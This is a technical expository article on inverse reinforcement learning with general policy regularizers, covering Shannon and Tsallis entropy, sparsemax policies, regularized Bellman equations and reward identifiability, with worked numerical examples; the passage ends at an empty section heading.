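# Inverse reinforcement learning with general policy regularizers

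## Inferring rewards from behavior, and why a regularizer is needed

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward and an algorithm searches for behavior that collects as much of it as possible. In the inverse problem, we observe behavior, such as the routes that drivers take, and infer which reward the drivers could have been pursuing. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021), Kalman posed the problem for quadratic cost functions in 1964, and economists used versions of it in the 1970s to estimate utility functions.

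Inferring a reward is useful because it may still hold when circumstances change and copying past behavior no longer works. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Danish car taxes, which have varied so little that past sales cannot show what a large cut would do, though a model of what buyers want can be used to predict it. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning they know of fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

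Many rewards fit the same behavior. To address this, analysts usually assume that the demonstrator (the person or machine being observed) maximizes reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, measured by Shannon entropy. They could instead regularize with many other convex functions, and the inferred reward depends on the choice.

### Markov decision processes and the inverse problem

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition law P(s′|s,a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, by which rewards lose weight with each step of delay. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The standard agent looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return,

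E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ].

Write V(s) for the best return attainable from state s. The action value is then

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)],

the reward for an action now plus the discounted value of what follows. An agent that knows Q needs no further planning: in each state it takes the action with the highest Q.

In the inverse problem, the analyst knows the demonstrator's policy and everything in the MDP except the reward r. Real data contain only a finite record of states and actions, but if the demonstrator keeps returning to every state, the share of visits to s on which it takes action a converges to π(a|s). Cao and colleagues use this to separate the statistical task of estimating the policy from explaining it with a reward, which stays hard even when the policy is known.

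### Why the problem is degenerate without a regularizer

Suppose the reward is the same number c for every state and action. Every policy then earns c/(1 − γ), so every policy is optimal and the constant reward explains any observed behavior. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified this degeneracy, the existence of a large set of rewards that make the observed policy optimal, as a key issue. Conversely, as Amin and Singh point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an agent that cares about nothing may behave in any way, so it may happen to behave exactly like one with a goal.

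Banning constant rewards does not help much. A reward of 1 for whatever the demonstrator does in each state, and 0 for everything else, makes the observed policy the only optimal one but adds no information to it. Ng and Russell dealt with this by using linear programming to choose, among the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as far as possible from other policies. Similar methods are still in use. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) combines a penalty on rewards that make unobserved actions look optimal with a search for the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a deliberately poor baseline policy. These rules return a single reward, but the preference for that reward comes from the analyst, not from the behavior.

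Inferring rewards is also difficult because demonstrators make mistakes. A reward-maximizing agent takes different actions in the same state only if they are equally valuable, yet most policies that researchers estimate from data are mixed, as Rawat and Rust note. If the analyst assumes the demonstrator is optimal, a single slip implies that the demonstrator was indifferent between the two actions, and a demonstrator who eventually tries every action in every state must be indifferent among all of them.

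*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) illustrates this problem with a simulated helicopter. The paper compares two methods for recovering the cost function from five flights of 100 time steps each, generated by adding noise to a controller that was optimal for hovering. The method that assumed the flights were optimal did badly, because no cost function had an optimal trajectory with the features of the noisy flights. The paper's own method allowed for randomness, and its controller did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost.

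### Adding a convex function of the policy

Both difficulties ease once the agent also cares how it spreads its probability. In a regularized MDP the agent maximizes

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − Ω(π(·|sₜ)) ) ],

where the policy regularizer Ω takes the action probabilities in one state and returns a number. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, worked out the general theory, which requires very little of Ω beyond its shape.

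The possible inputs to Ω form the probability simplex: all the ways of dividing a total probability of 1 among the actions. With three actions it is a triangle. Each corner stands for always taking one action, and the centre for choosing evenly among the three. A function on the triangle is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph, as with a bowl. It is strictly convex if the line lies above the graph everywhere between its ends, so that the bowl has no flat or straight stretches. (Geist and colleagues assume strong convexity, which also keeps the curvature above some fixed minimum.)

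Expected Q is linear in the probabilities, so its graph over the triangle is a tilted plane. The plane is highest at a corner or, when actions tie, along a whole edge or over the whole triangle. Subtracting a strictly convex function Ω turns the plane into a dome with a single highest point, so every reward has exactly one optimal policy. Convexity alone would not be enough, since Ω = 0 is convex and still allows ties.

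*Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su and colleagues, 2020) looks for the reward r that maximizes the demonstrator's regularized return under r minus the best regularized return any policy could get under r. This difference is never positive, and it is zero only when the demonstrator's policy is optimal for r. Without the regularizer Ω, a constant reward scores zero for every demonstrator, so it is always a solution. With Ω, the optimal policy under a constant reward is the one policy that minimizes Ω in every state, so a constant reward explains only that policy.

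### The Shannon-entropy baseline

The standard choice of Ω goes back to Ziebart and colleagues. The Shannon entropy of the policy in a state is H = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and largest when it chooses evenly. Setting Ω = −λH, with a strength λ above zero, gives the softmax policy

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/λ),

and the value of the state changes from the maximum of Q to a smoothed maximum, λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ). The Q in the formula already includes the regularizer's effect on future steps.

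Our running example has one state and three actions with values Q = (2, 1.5, 0), and uses λ = 1. The exponentials are about 7.39, 4.48 and 1, so softmax gives the probabilities (0.574, 0.348, 0.078). Always taking the first action scores 2 on the regularized objective, since its entropy is zero. Choosing uniformly at random scores 2.27, from 1.17 in expected value and 1.10 in entropy. The softmax policy's expected value is a third of a unit lower than the best action's, but its entropy brings its score to 2.55, the maximum for any policy.

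The strength λ sets how much value the agent will give up for randomness. At λ = 0.5 the example's probabilities sharpen to (0.721, 0.265, 0.013), and at λ = 2 they flatten to (0.466, 0.363, 0.171). As λ goes to zero, the agent becomes the ordinary maximizer. Geist and colleagues show that with Shannon entropy the demonstrator loses at most λ log |A| / (1 − γ) in ordinary return, where |A| is the number of actions. We cannot infer λ from behavior alone, because doubling both the reward and λ leaves the policy unchanged, so the choice of λ in effect sets the scale of the inferred reward.

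An analyst can invert the formula to infer differences in action values from action frequencies. The difference between two action values is λ times the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so if λ = 1, frequencies of 0.574 and 0.348 imply that the first action is worth 0.5 more than the second. Without a regularizer, the same frequencies would imply that all three actions were worth the same.

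Researchers explain the agent's randomness in different ways. Ziebart and colleagues gave a statistical argument. Among all policies that reproduce the observed averages of chosen features, the one with the highest causal entropy adds the fewest assumptions, and it also minimizes the worst-case prediction loss. Causal entropy counts only the randomness of each action, given what the agent knows at the time. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a bonus for the entropy of whole trajectories would also favor actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. They interpret the softmax as a model of random mistakes. Economists derive the same formula from an agent who makes no mistakes but whose payoffs include shocks that the observer cannot see and that follow an extreme value distribution.

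### Potential shaping

One ambiguity survives every regularizer. Attach an arbitrary number η(s) to each state and replace the reward by

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + η(s) − γ E[η(s′)].

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that this change, called potential shaping, preserves optimal policies. They also showed that rescaling is the only other change guaranteed to do so without more knowledge of the MDP.

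Consider two states, A and B, with γ = 0.9. In each the agent can stay or move to the other, and the only reward is 1 for staying in B. Now let η(A) = 0 and η(B) = 10. With no regularizer, the numbers are these:

| State and action | Reward | Shaped reward | Q | Shaped Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| A, move to B | 0 | −9 | 9 | 9 |
| B, stay | 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| B, move to A | 0 | 10 | 8.1 | 18.1 |

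Under the shaped reward, the best plan is still to go to B and stay there, even though the reward looks like that of an agent who hates going to B and loves leaving it. The 9 the agent loses on entering B is the discounted value of the 10 it gets on leaving. Both action values in B have risen by 10, so the gap between them is still 1.9.

The same argument works with a regularizer. Adding a constant to all the action values in a state raises the regularized objective by the same amount for every policy, so the optimal policy doesn't change, for any Ω. Jeon and colleagues prove this for regularized MDPs in general. Even if we know a softmax policy exactly, the reward therefore still has one free number per state, which we can determine only with further information, such as behavior under different dynamics.

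### What depends on the choice of regularizer

Shannon entropy is used because it is convenient and well grounded in statistics, but neither reason shows that people or machines err in the way it implies. Under softmax with λ = 1, each extra unit of value multiplies the odds of an action by about 2.7, whether the actions being compared are excellent or terrible. Changing Ω changes how often the demonstrator is assumed to take worse actions, so the same observed frequencies lead to different inferred values.

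The choice of regularizer also determines the policy's support, the set of actions with positive probability. Softmax gives every action positive probability, however bad the action is. Gleave and Toyer count this as an advantage for modeling humans, since no demonstration is then impossible under the model. But softmax cannot represent a demonstrator who has ruled out an action. Geist and colleagues give the alternative Ω = ½(Σₐ π(a|s)² − 1), the negative of a Tsallis entropy, which leads to a policy that can assign zero probability to poor actions.

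The choice of regularizer also affects what the analyst can learn about the reward. The analyst can determine a value gap exactly from a positive softmax probability, but can infer from a sparse policy's zero only that the action was bad enough to drop. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow a broad class of convex regularizers and conclude that identifying a reward up to potential shaping depends on using entropy regularization. Geist and colleagues left open which regularizer suits which context.

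### Regularizing the policy and regularizing the reward

A second kind of regularizer appears in the same literature, often in the same formula. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, work with a cost c, which is a reward with its sign reversed, and choose it to maximize

−ψ(c) + min_π ( −H(π) + E_π[c(s,a)] ) − E_πE[c(s,a)],

where πE is the expert's policy and the expectations are discounted sums. The entropy H belongs to the policy. The function ψ belongs to the cost: it is a convex penalty on the whole table of costs, and Ho and Ermon introduced it because a cost that can take any value for every state and action easily overfits a finite set of demonstrations.

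Changing the policy regularizer changes what an agent with a given reward would do, whereas changing the cost regularizer ψ affects only which cost function the learner infers. Ho and Ermon show that ψ determines how to measure the distance between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair. If ψ is constant, the learned policy must match the expert's occupancy measure exactly. With the ψ that Ho and Ermon propose, the distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how well a classifier could distinguish the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's.

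The method can run without a policy regularizer. Ho and Ermon weight the entropy term by λ, which they set to zero in eight of their nine control tasks. The exception was a simulated reaching arm, where λ = 0.001 brought a small improvement. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), on imitation among several agents, restates the objective and keeps ψ and H as separate terms.

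## How a convex regularizer turns action values into a policy

Planning in a regularized MDP has two parts: a small optimization problem in each state, and an equation that links the states. Suppose the agent already knows the action values in its current state, and let p be a candidate list of action probabilities. The agent chooses p to maximize

⟨p, Q⟩ − Ω(p),

where ⟨p, Q⟩ = Σₐ p(a) Q(s,a) is the expected action value. Geist and colleagues build their whole theory on this problem. The best attainable value, as a function of the action values, is the convex conjugate of Ω:

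Ω*(Q) = max_p { ⟨p, Q⟩ − Ω(p) }.

For negative Shannon entropy the conjugate is the smoothed maximum, which is 2.55 in the running example.

The optimal policy is the gradient of the conjugate, ∇Ω*(Q). For a fixed p, ⟨p, Q⟩ − Ω(p) is a linear function of Q with slope p, and Ω* is the upper envelope of these functions over all p. At any given Q, the function for the best p touches the envelope. If only one p is best, the envelope has slope p there. A small rise in one action's value therefore raises the value of the state by that amount times the action's probability. In the example, raising the first value from 2 to 2.01 raises the smoothed maximum by 0.0057, in line with the first action's probability of 0.574. With no regularizer, the envelope is the ordinary maximum of Q. It has a kink wherever the best actions tie, so it has no single slope there and more than one policy is optimal.

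### The regularized Bellman equation

The action values themselves depend on what the agent will do later. The regularized Bellman equation ties the two together:

V(s) = Ω*(Q(s,·)), with Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)].

Since V appears on both sides, we need to show that the equation has exactly one solution. Two properties of the conjugate are enough. Raising action values never lowers Ω*, and adding a constant c to every action value in a state adds exactly c to Ω*. If two guesses at V differ by at most δ in every state, putting each through the right-hand side of the equation gives action values that differ by at most γδ, because future value is weighted by γ. By the two properties, the new state values also differ by at most γδ. Each pass therefore shrinks the largest difference to at most γ times its previous size, so the operation is a contraction, and repeated passes converge to the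 same V from any starting guess.

In the two-state example used for potential shaping, only staying in B gives a reward. With Shannon entropy and λ = 1, the first pass from a guess of zero gives values of 0.69 for A and 1.31 for B. Further passes converge to 10.94 and 11.70, and 68 passes guarantee an error below 0.01. Under the resulting policy, the agent moves from A to B with probability 0.67 and stays in B with probability 0.84. The state values are higher than the 9 and 10 of the unregularized problem because they include the entropy bonus.

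Geist and colleagues show that the policy ∇Ω*(Q) is optimal over the whole future by comparing it with an arbitrary policy π. Following π for one step can't give more than the maximum Ω*(Q). Because higher future values never lower present ones, applying this bound repeatedly shows that the regularized value of π is at most V in every state. The policy ∇Ω*(Q) reaches V. When Ω is strictly convex, it is the only policy that does so in every state, because any such policy must solve the one-state problem in each state, and that problem has only one solution.

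Ordinary planning methods also work with a regularizer. Geist and colleagues describe a scheme that alternates between taking the policy ∇Ω*(Q) and evaluating it for m steps. This is value iteration when m = 1 and policy iteration when m is infinite. Their bounds on accumulated approximation error are the same as for the unregularized scheme, so their theory does not explain why regularized algorithms often do better in practice. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) applies the same framework to agents that see only part of the state.

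### The optimality conditions in one state

The conjugate gives the policy in compact form but hides the question of which actions get zero probability. For that we can write out the constraints. The probabilities must sum to 1, and none may be negative. Attach a multiplier μ to the sum and a multiplier ν(a) ≥ 0 to each non-negativity constraint. Where Ω is differentiable, the optimality conditions (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker, or KKT, conditions) are

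Q(a) − ∂Ω/∂p(a) = μ − ν(a), and ν(a) p(a) = 0, for every action a.

The left side is the net marginal value of action a, which is the rate at which extra probability on a increases expected value minus the rate at which it increases the regularizer. If two actions in use had different net marginal values, the agent could gain by shifting probability to the one with the higher value, so at the optimum all actions in use have the same net marginal value, μ. An unused action may have a lower net marginal value, and ν(a) is how far it falls below μ. Because the objective is concave and the constraints are linear, any p that meets these conditions is optimal.

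In the running example with Ω = ½(Σₐ p(a)² − 1), ∂Ω/∂p(a) = p(a) and the optimal policy is sparsemax, which gives (0.75, 0.25, 0). The net marginal values are 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 for the first action, 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25 for the second and 0 for the third. The third action's multiplier is therefore 1.25, and its value would have to rise by more than 1.25 before the agent began to use it. Under Shannon entropy, ∂Ω/∂p(a) = log p(a) + 1, and the softmax probabilities give all three actions a net marginal value of 1.55, so none has a shortfall.

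### Steepness

The two regularizers differ in how they behave near the boundary of the simplex, where some action has zero probability. Let p be a policy on the boundary and p′ a policy that gives every action positive probability, and move p a small fraction t of the way toward p′. The regularizer Ω is steep if the reduction in Ω per unit of movement,

[ Ω(p) − Ω((1 − t)p + t p′) ] / t,

grows without bound as t goes to zero, for every such p and p′. For a convex function that is differentiable inside the simplex, this amounts to a gradient along the simplex that becomes infinite at the boundary. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour state the condition in terms of the gradient, and prove that negative Shannon entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference policy both satisfy it.

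Suppose an agent with two actions always takes the first, and its policy then moves a fraction t of the way toward an even split. With Shannon entropy and λ = 1, the reduction in Ω divided by t is 3.15 at t = 0.01 and 5.45 at t = 0.0001, and it grows without limit as t approaches 0. With the quadratic regularizer, this ratio approaches ½.

If Ω is steep, the non-negativity constraints do not bind. Moving from p toward p′ changes the expected action value at the constant rate ⟨p′ − p, Q⟩, which is finite even if very negative. For small enough t, the reduction in Ω outweighs any such loss, so no policy on the boundary can be optimal, however low the values of the actions it excludes. The optimal policy therefore gives every action positive probability, so every ν(a) is zero and the conditions reduce to Q(a) − ∂Ω/∂p(a) = μ for all actions.

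If Ω instead has a finite gradient at some boundary policy p, we can find action values that make p optimal. We set Q(a) equal to ∂Ω/∂p(a) for every action that p uses, and to any number no higher than ∂Ω/∂p(a) for every other action. The conditions then hold with μ = 0. Such a regularizer can give some actions zero probability, but does not always do so. For example, under the quadratic regularizer, the values (0.3, 0.1, 0) give the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), with all three actions in use because their values are close.

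Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with a single state and two actions worth 0 and 2. Under Shannon entropy the agent takes the worse action with probability 0.12, and under the quadratic regularizer it never does. Both regularizers are strictly convex, so both give a unique policy, but the quadratic one is not steep.

The difference may be hard to see in a finite record of behavior. Under softmax with λ = 1, an action worth 10 less than its only alternative has a probability of about 0.00005, so it would appear on average once in about 22,000 decisions. An action's absence from the data therefore does not by itself show that the demonstrator's regularizer isn't steep.

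### Separable regularizers and a test for sparsity

Checking the definition of steepness directly is awkward, but there is a large family of regularizers for which it comes down to one derivative. Yang, Li and Zhang (2019), in *A Regularized Approach to Sparse Optimal Policy in Reinforcement Learning*, study regularizers of the form

Ω(p) = −λ Σₐ p(a) φ(p(a)),

where φ is a function of a single probability. Shannon entropy corresponds to φ(x) = −log x. Write f(x) = xφ(x). If f is strictly concave, Ω is strictly convex and the derivative f′ is decreasing, so it has an inverse, which we call g. The derivative of Ω with respect to p(a) is −λf′(p(a)), and the optimality condition for an action in use becomes f′(p(a)) = (μ − Q(a))/λ. Solving for the probability gives the policy formula, as Jeon and colleagues state it:

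π(a|s) = max{ g((μ(s) − Q(s,a))/λ), 0 }.

The multiplier μ(s) takes whatever value makes the probabilities sum to 1. Jeon and colleagues knew of an explicit relation between values and policy only for Tsallis entropy at q = 1 (which is Shannon entropy), q = 2 and q = ∞. For other members of the family, a computer can find μ(s) by bisection, since raising μ(s) can only lower the sum of the probabilities.

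An action drops out when even its first sliver of probability would have a net marginal value no greater than μ. That happens when

Q(s,a) ≤ μ(s) − λ f′(0),

where f′(0) is the limit of f′(x) as x goes to zero. If the limit is infinite, no finite action value meets the condition, and the regularizer is steep. If the limit is finite, a bad enough action gets zero probability. Yang and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions for sparse optimal policies, and for this family the test is whether the derivative of xφ(x) stays finite at zero.

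The table applies the test to five regularizers. The last column is for the case of two actions and λ = 1, where the agent stops choosing the worse action once the gap between their values reaches f′(0) − f′(1).

| Regularizer | φ(x) | Derivative of xφ(x) | Limit at x = 0 | Gap at which the worse action drops out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | −log x | −log x − 1 | infinite | never |
| Tsallis, q = 2 | ½(1 − x) | ½ − x | ½ | 1 |
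| Exponential | e − eˣ | e − (1 + x)eˣ | e − 1 ≈ 1.72 | 2e − 1 ≈ 4.44 |
| Cosine | cos(πx/2) | cos(πx/2) − (πx/2) sin(πx/2) | 1 | 1 + π/2 ≈ 2.57 |
| Sine | 1 − sin(πx/2) | 1 − sin(πx/2) − (πx/2) cos(πx/2) | 1 | 1 |

For Tsallis entropy, φ(x) = k(1 − x^(q−1))/(q − 1) with k > 0, and Shannon entropy is the limiting case q → 1. When 0 < q ≤ 1, φ(x) goes to infinity as x approaches 0, so the regularizer is steep and the policy keeps every action in use. When q > 1, the limit is k/(q − 1), which is finite, so the policy can give some actions zero probability.

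Geist and colleagues assume a strongly convex regularizer, which guarantees that the policy changes at most in proportion to the change in action values. The cosine regularizer is not strongly convex when there are three or more actions, because the second derivative of xφ(x) vanishes at zero. It is still strictly convex, so the optimal policy is unique, but very small probabilities can respond sharply to slight changes in action values.

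The sine regularizer has a more serious problem, which is that Ω can fail to be convex. The function x(1 − sin(πx/2)) is concave only up to about x = 0.69 and convex above that. Ω is still convex with two actions, but not with three. At λ = 1, Ω is 0 for the policy (1, 0, 0) and −0.2079 for (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and at their midpoint it is −0.1032, slightly above the average of those two values, −0.1039. Some action values then have more than one optimal policy, and the uniqueness result no longer applies. Anyone using this regularizer with many actions should check that the fitted policy stays in the region where Ω is convex.

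### The same problem over occupancy measures

So far the agent has chosen probabilities state by state. We can also describe the problem in terms of the policy's occupancy measure d(s,a), scaled here so that the frequencies sum to 1. The total for a state is d(s) = Σₐ d(s,a), and we can recover the policy as π(a|s) = d(s,a)/d(s) wherever d(s) is positive. In a state the agent never visits, the choice of probabilities makes no difference.

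A table of non-negative numbers is a valid occupancy measure exactly when it satisfies the Bellman flow constraints,

d(s) = (1 − γ) ρ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s|s′,a′) d(s′,a′) for every state s,

where ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s. In words, visits to a state come either from starting there or from moving there. These constraints are linear in d. The agent's problem, multiplied by 1 − γ, is to maximize

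Σ_{s,a} d(s,a) r(s,a) − F(d), where F(d) = Σₛ d(s) Ω(π(·|s)).

The objective is generally not concave in the policy, because an action chosen now changes how often later states are visited. The reward part is linear in d, so whether the objective is concave in d depends on the shape of F. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (Neu, Jonsson and Gómez, 2017) had earlier given a convex-programming treatment for agents that maximize undiscounted average reward, and connected it to regularized Bellman equations.

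The link to the Bellman equation also holds with discounting. Attach a multiplier V(s) to the flow constraint in each state. For every state-action pair in use, the optimality condition is then

r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s) = ∂F/∂d(s,a).

The multipliers are the regularized state values V(s), and the first two terms are the action value Q(s,a). The derivative of F therefore equals Q(s,a) − V(s), which is how far the action's value is above or below the state's value. For Shannon entropy, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour calculate this derivative as λ log π(a|s), which gives back the softmax formula.

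Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (Proposition 3.1) prove that F is convex if the policy regularizer Ω is convex, and strictly convex if Ω is strictly convex. In an even mixture of two occupancy measures, the policy in each state is an average of the two original policies, weighted by how often each visits the state. By convexity, Ω at this averaged policy is at most the same weighted average of Ω at the two policies, and summing over states gives the result for F. If Ω is strictly convex, the inequality is strict in any state that both policies visit and where they differ. Two different valid occupancy measures always have such a state, because otherwise a single policy could generate both measures, and each policy has only one occupancy measure.

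Jeon and colleagues had written that a strictly convex Ω does not guarantee a strictly convex F, and they cited proofs only for Shannon entropy and for Tsallis entropy at q = 2. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour present their proposition as showing the contrary, and it does for the agent's problem, since the agent can choose only among valid occupancy measures. But Jeon and colleagues defined F for arbitrary distributions over states and actions, and their claim holds there. If we fix the policy and move weight from one state to another, ignoring the flow constraints, F changes linearly, so it cannot be strictly convex on that larger set.

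Steepness also applies to this formulation, where it means that the gradient of F becomes infinite wherever some d(s,a) reaches zero. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that if F is steep and the agent can reach every state, the optimal occupancy measure gives positive weight to every state-action pair, for any reward. Shannon entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence are steep, but sparse Tsallis entropy is not, so with it some of the constraints d(s,a) ≥ 0 can be active at the optimum.

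## Tsallis entropy and policies that rule actions out

Tsallis entropy is a family of entropies with an index q > 0:

S(p) = (k/(q − 1)) (1 − Σₐ p(a)^q),

where k is a positive constant. Like Shannon entropy, it is zero when one action is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely. Da Costa and Modenesi (2026), in *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence*, trace it to 1988, when the physicist Constantino Tsallis proposed it for systems that standard statistical mechanics describes badly, such as gases with long-range interactions.

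At q = 1 the formula gives 0/0, so we take the limit as q approaches 1. For q close to 1, p^q is approximately p + (q − 1) p log p. Summing over actions gives 1 + (q − 1) Σ p log p, so S approaches −k Σ p log p, which is Shannon entropy when k = 1.

The conventional alternative is q = 2 with k = ½, which gives S = ½(1 − Σ p²), half the probability that two independent draws from the policy pick different actions. It rewards rare actions much less than Shannon entropy does. If a policy that always picks one action shifts 1 percent of its probability to another, Shannon entropy rises by 0.056 and this entropy by 0.0099. With n equally likely actions, this entropy is (n − 1)/(2n), which stays below ½, while Shannon entropy is log n and grows without limit.

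### Computing sparsemax

Set Ω = −λS with q = 2 and k = ½. Apart from a constant, the agent's objective in one state is

⟨p, Q⟩ − (λ/2) Σₐ p(a)² = −(λ/2) Σₐ (p(a) − Q(a)/λ)² + constant.

The best policy is therefore the point on the simplex nearest to the vector z = Q/λ. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, named this projection sparsemax and proposed it as a replacement for softmax in classifiers and neural networks.

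By the optimality conditions, every action in use has probability z(a) − τ, with the same threshold τ for all of them, and every action with z(a) ≤ τ has probability zero. (In the notation used for those conditions, λτ is the common net marginal value μ.) If K actions are in use, their probabilities sum to 1 only if τ is the sum of their z values, minus 1, divided by K. A better action never gets less probability than a worse one, so the actions in use are the K best, and only K remains to be found. The whole calculation takes four steps, shown here for Q = (2, 1.5, 0) and λ = 1:

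1. Sort the z values from highest to lowest: 2, 1.5, 0.
2. Find the support. The i-th action in the order is in use if 1 + i·z₍ᵢ₎ is greater than the sum of the top i values. For the best action, 3 > 2. For the next, 4 > 3.5. For the last, 1 < 3.5, so the support has two actions.
3. Compute the threshold: τ = (2 + 1.5 − 1)/2 = 1.25.
4. Subtract τ from every value and replace negative results with zero: (0.75, 0.25, 0).

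The test in step 2 can be rearranged to say that an action gets positive probability exactly when the leads of the better actions over it add up to less than λ. The second action trails the first by 0.5, so it stays. The third trails the first two by 2 and 1.5, a total of 3.5, so it drops out. The number of better actions matters as well as the size of their leads. For example, an action that trails five others by 0.25 each gets no probability at λ = 1, because the leads total 1.25.

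As long as the support stays the same, the policy is linear in Q. Raising the first action's value from 2 to 2.1 changes the policy to (0.8, 0.2, 0). Small changes in the third action's value don't affect the policy.

### Sparse MDPs

Lee, Choi and Oh (2017), in *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization*, applied this regularizer at every step of an MDP and called the result a sparse MDP. Its Bellman equation uses the conjugate for q = 2,

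V(s) = λ [ ½ Σ (z(a)² − τ²) + ½ ],

where the sum runs over the actions in use. In the running example the value is 2.0625, made up of 1.875 in expected action value and 0.1875 in entropy. The smoothed maximum under Shannon entropy was 2.55.

In the two-state example, only staying in B gives a reward. Under Tsallis entropy with λ = 1, the value of staying in B exceeds that of moving to A by more than 1, so the agent always stays. In A, the value of moving to B exceeds that of staying by 0.898, so the agent moves with probability 0.95. The values of A and B are 9.003 and 10, compared with 9 and 10 without regularization. Under Shannon entropy with the same λ, the agent left B 16 percent of the time.

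The strength λ controls how many actions the policy uses. With the action values held at (2, 1.5, 0), the agent uses only the best action when λ is 0.5 or less, two actions when λ is between 0.5 and 3.5, and all three above that. At λ = 5 the policy is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). Yang and colleagues prove that, for every regularizer in their family with a finite slope at zero, the policy shrinks toward one action per state as λ goes to zero and becomes uniform as λ goes to infinity. In a simulated vehicle-steering problem with 25 actions, Lee and colleagues raised λ from 0.1 to 100, and the share of actions in use rose from 24 to 99 percent. For softmax they report 79 to 100 percent. In theory that share is always 100 percent, so the lower figure presumably comes from rounding very small probabilities to zero.

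### Other values of q

To compare different values of q, it helps to set k = 1/q, which agrees with the conventional k = ½ at q = 2. For any q other than 1, the optimality conditions then give

p(a) = [ (q − 1)(Q(a) − μ)/λ ]₊^(1/(q−1)),

where [x]₊ means the larger of x and 0, and μ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, derive this formula for q > 1 and call the mapping α-entmax, with α in place of q. They use it to let translation models exclude implausible words.

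By the sparsity test given earlier, Tsallis entropy allows a policy to rule actions out only when q > 1, because the entropy's slope at zero probability is infinite for q ≤ 1 and finite for q > 1. When q > 1, an agent that always takes its best action would gain λ/(q − 1) per unit of probability from the regularizer by moving a little probability to another action. If the best action's value is higher by at least that much, the move is not worth making.

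The table shows the policy for Q = (2, 1.5, 0) and λ = 1, and how far the best action's Q-value must exceed every other action's for the policy to choose it with probability 1.

| q | Policy | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.482, 0.350, 0.168) | none is enough |
| 1 (softmax) | (0.574, 0.348, 0.078) | none is enough |
| 1.5 | (0.674, 0.326, 0) | 2 |
| 2 (sparsemax) | (0.75, 0.25, 0) | 1 |
| 3 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.5 |

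In *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses*, Blondel, Martins and Niculae (2019) derive the lead 1/(q − 1). They also prove that, for entropies that apply the same function to each probability and sum the results, a finite lead exists exactly when the policy can reach every point on the boundary of the simplex.

A value of q just above 1 makes little practical difference. At q = 1.01, the best action needs a lead of 100λ to exclude all the others. In the running example, the third action keeps some probability until q reaches about 1.42. Below q = 1, the policy gives bad actions more probability than softmax does. At q = 0.5 and λ = 1, an action's probability is 4/(μ − Q(a))², so it falls as the inverse square of μ − Q(a) instead of exponentially.

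The constant k matters when comparing values of q. In *Tsallis Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2019) extend the Bellman equation to every q > 0 and observe that policies become sparser as q rises, approaching the ordinary maximizer. They set k = 1, which changes the required lead to λq/(q − 1). This lead never falls below λ, so the second action in the running example keeps some probability at every finite q.

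Besides q = 1, 2 and ∞, there is an explicit solution at q = 1.5, for which Peters and colleagues found an exact method. Once the support is known, the condition that the probabilities sum to 1 is linear in the threshold at q = 2 and quadratic at q = 1.5, so sorting the actions and solving a quadratic equation is enough. At q = 4/3 and q = 5/4 the equation is a cubic and a quartic, which have unwieldy solution formulas. For other values of q above 1, bisection works well. After rescaling, the threshold lies in an interval shorter than 1, so 20 halvings locate it to within a millionth. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) describes a newer GPU solver that speeds up bisection by combining it with Halley's method, a fast root-finding technique.

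The policy formula is a shifted "q-exponential", whose sign convention varies between papers. Lee and colleagues define the q-exponential as [1 + (q − 1)x]₊^(1/(q−1)). Da Costa and Modenesi use the physicists' definition, which has 1 − q in place of q − 1. Under that definition, the same function has index 2 − q, and the cutoff that produces zeros appears for indices below 1. They review sparse policies alongside sparse attention and robust loss functions, and recommend learning q from data instead of fixing it in advance.

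### When most actions are irrelevant

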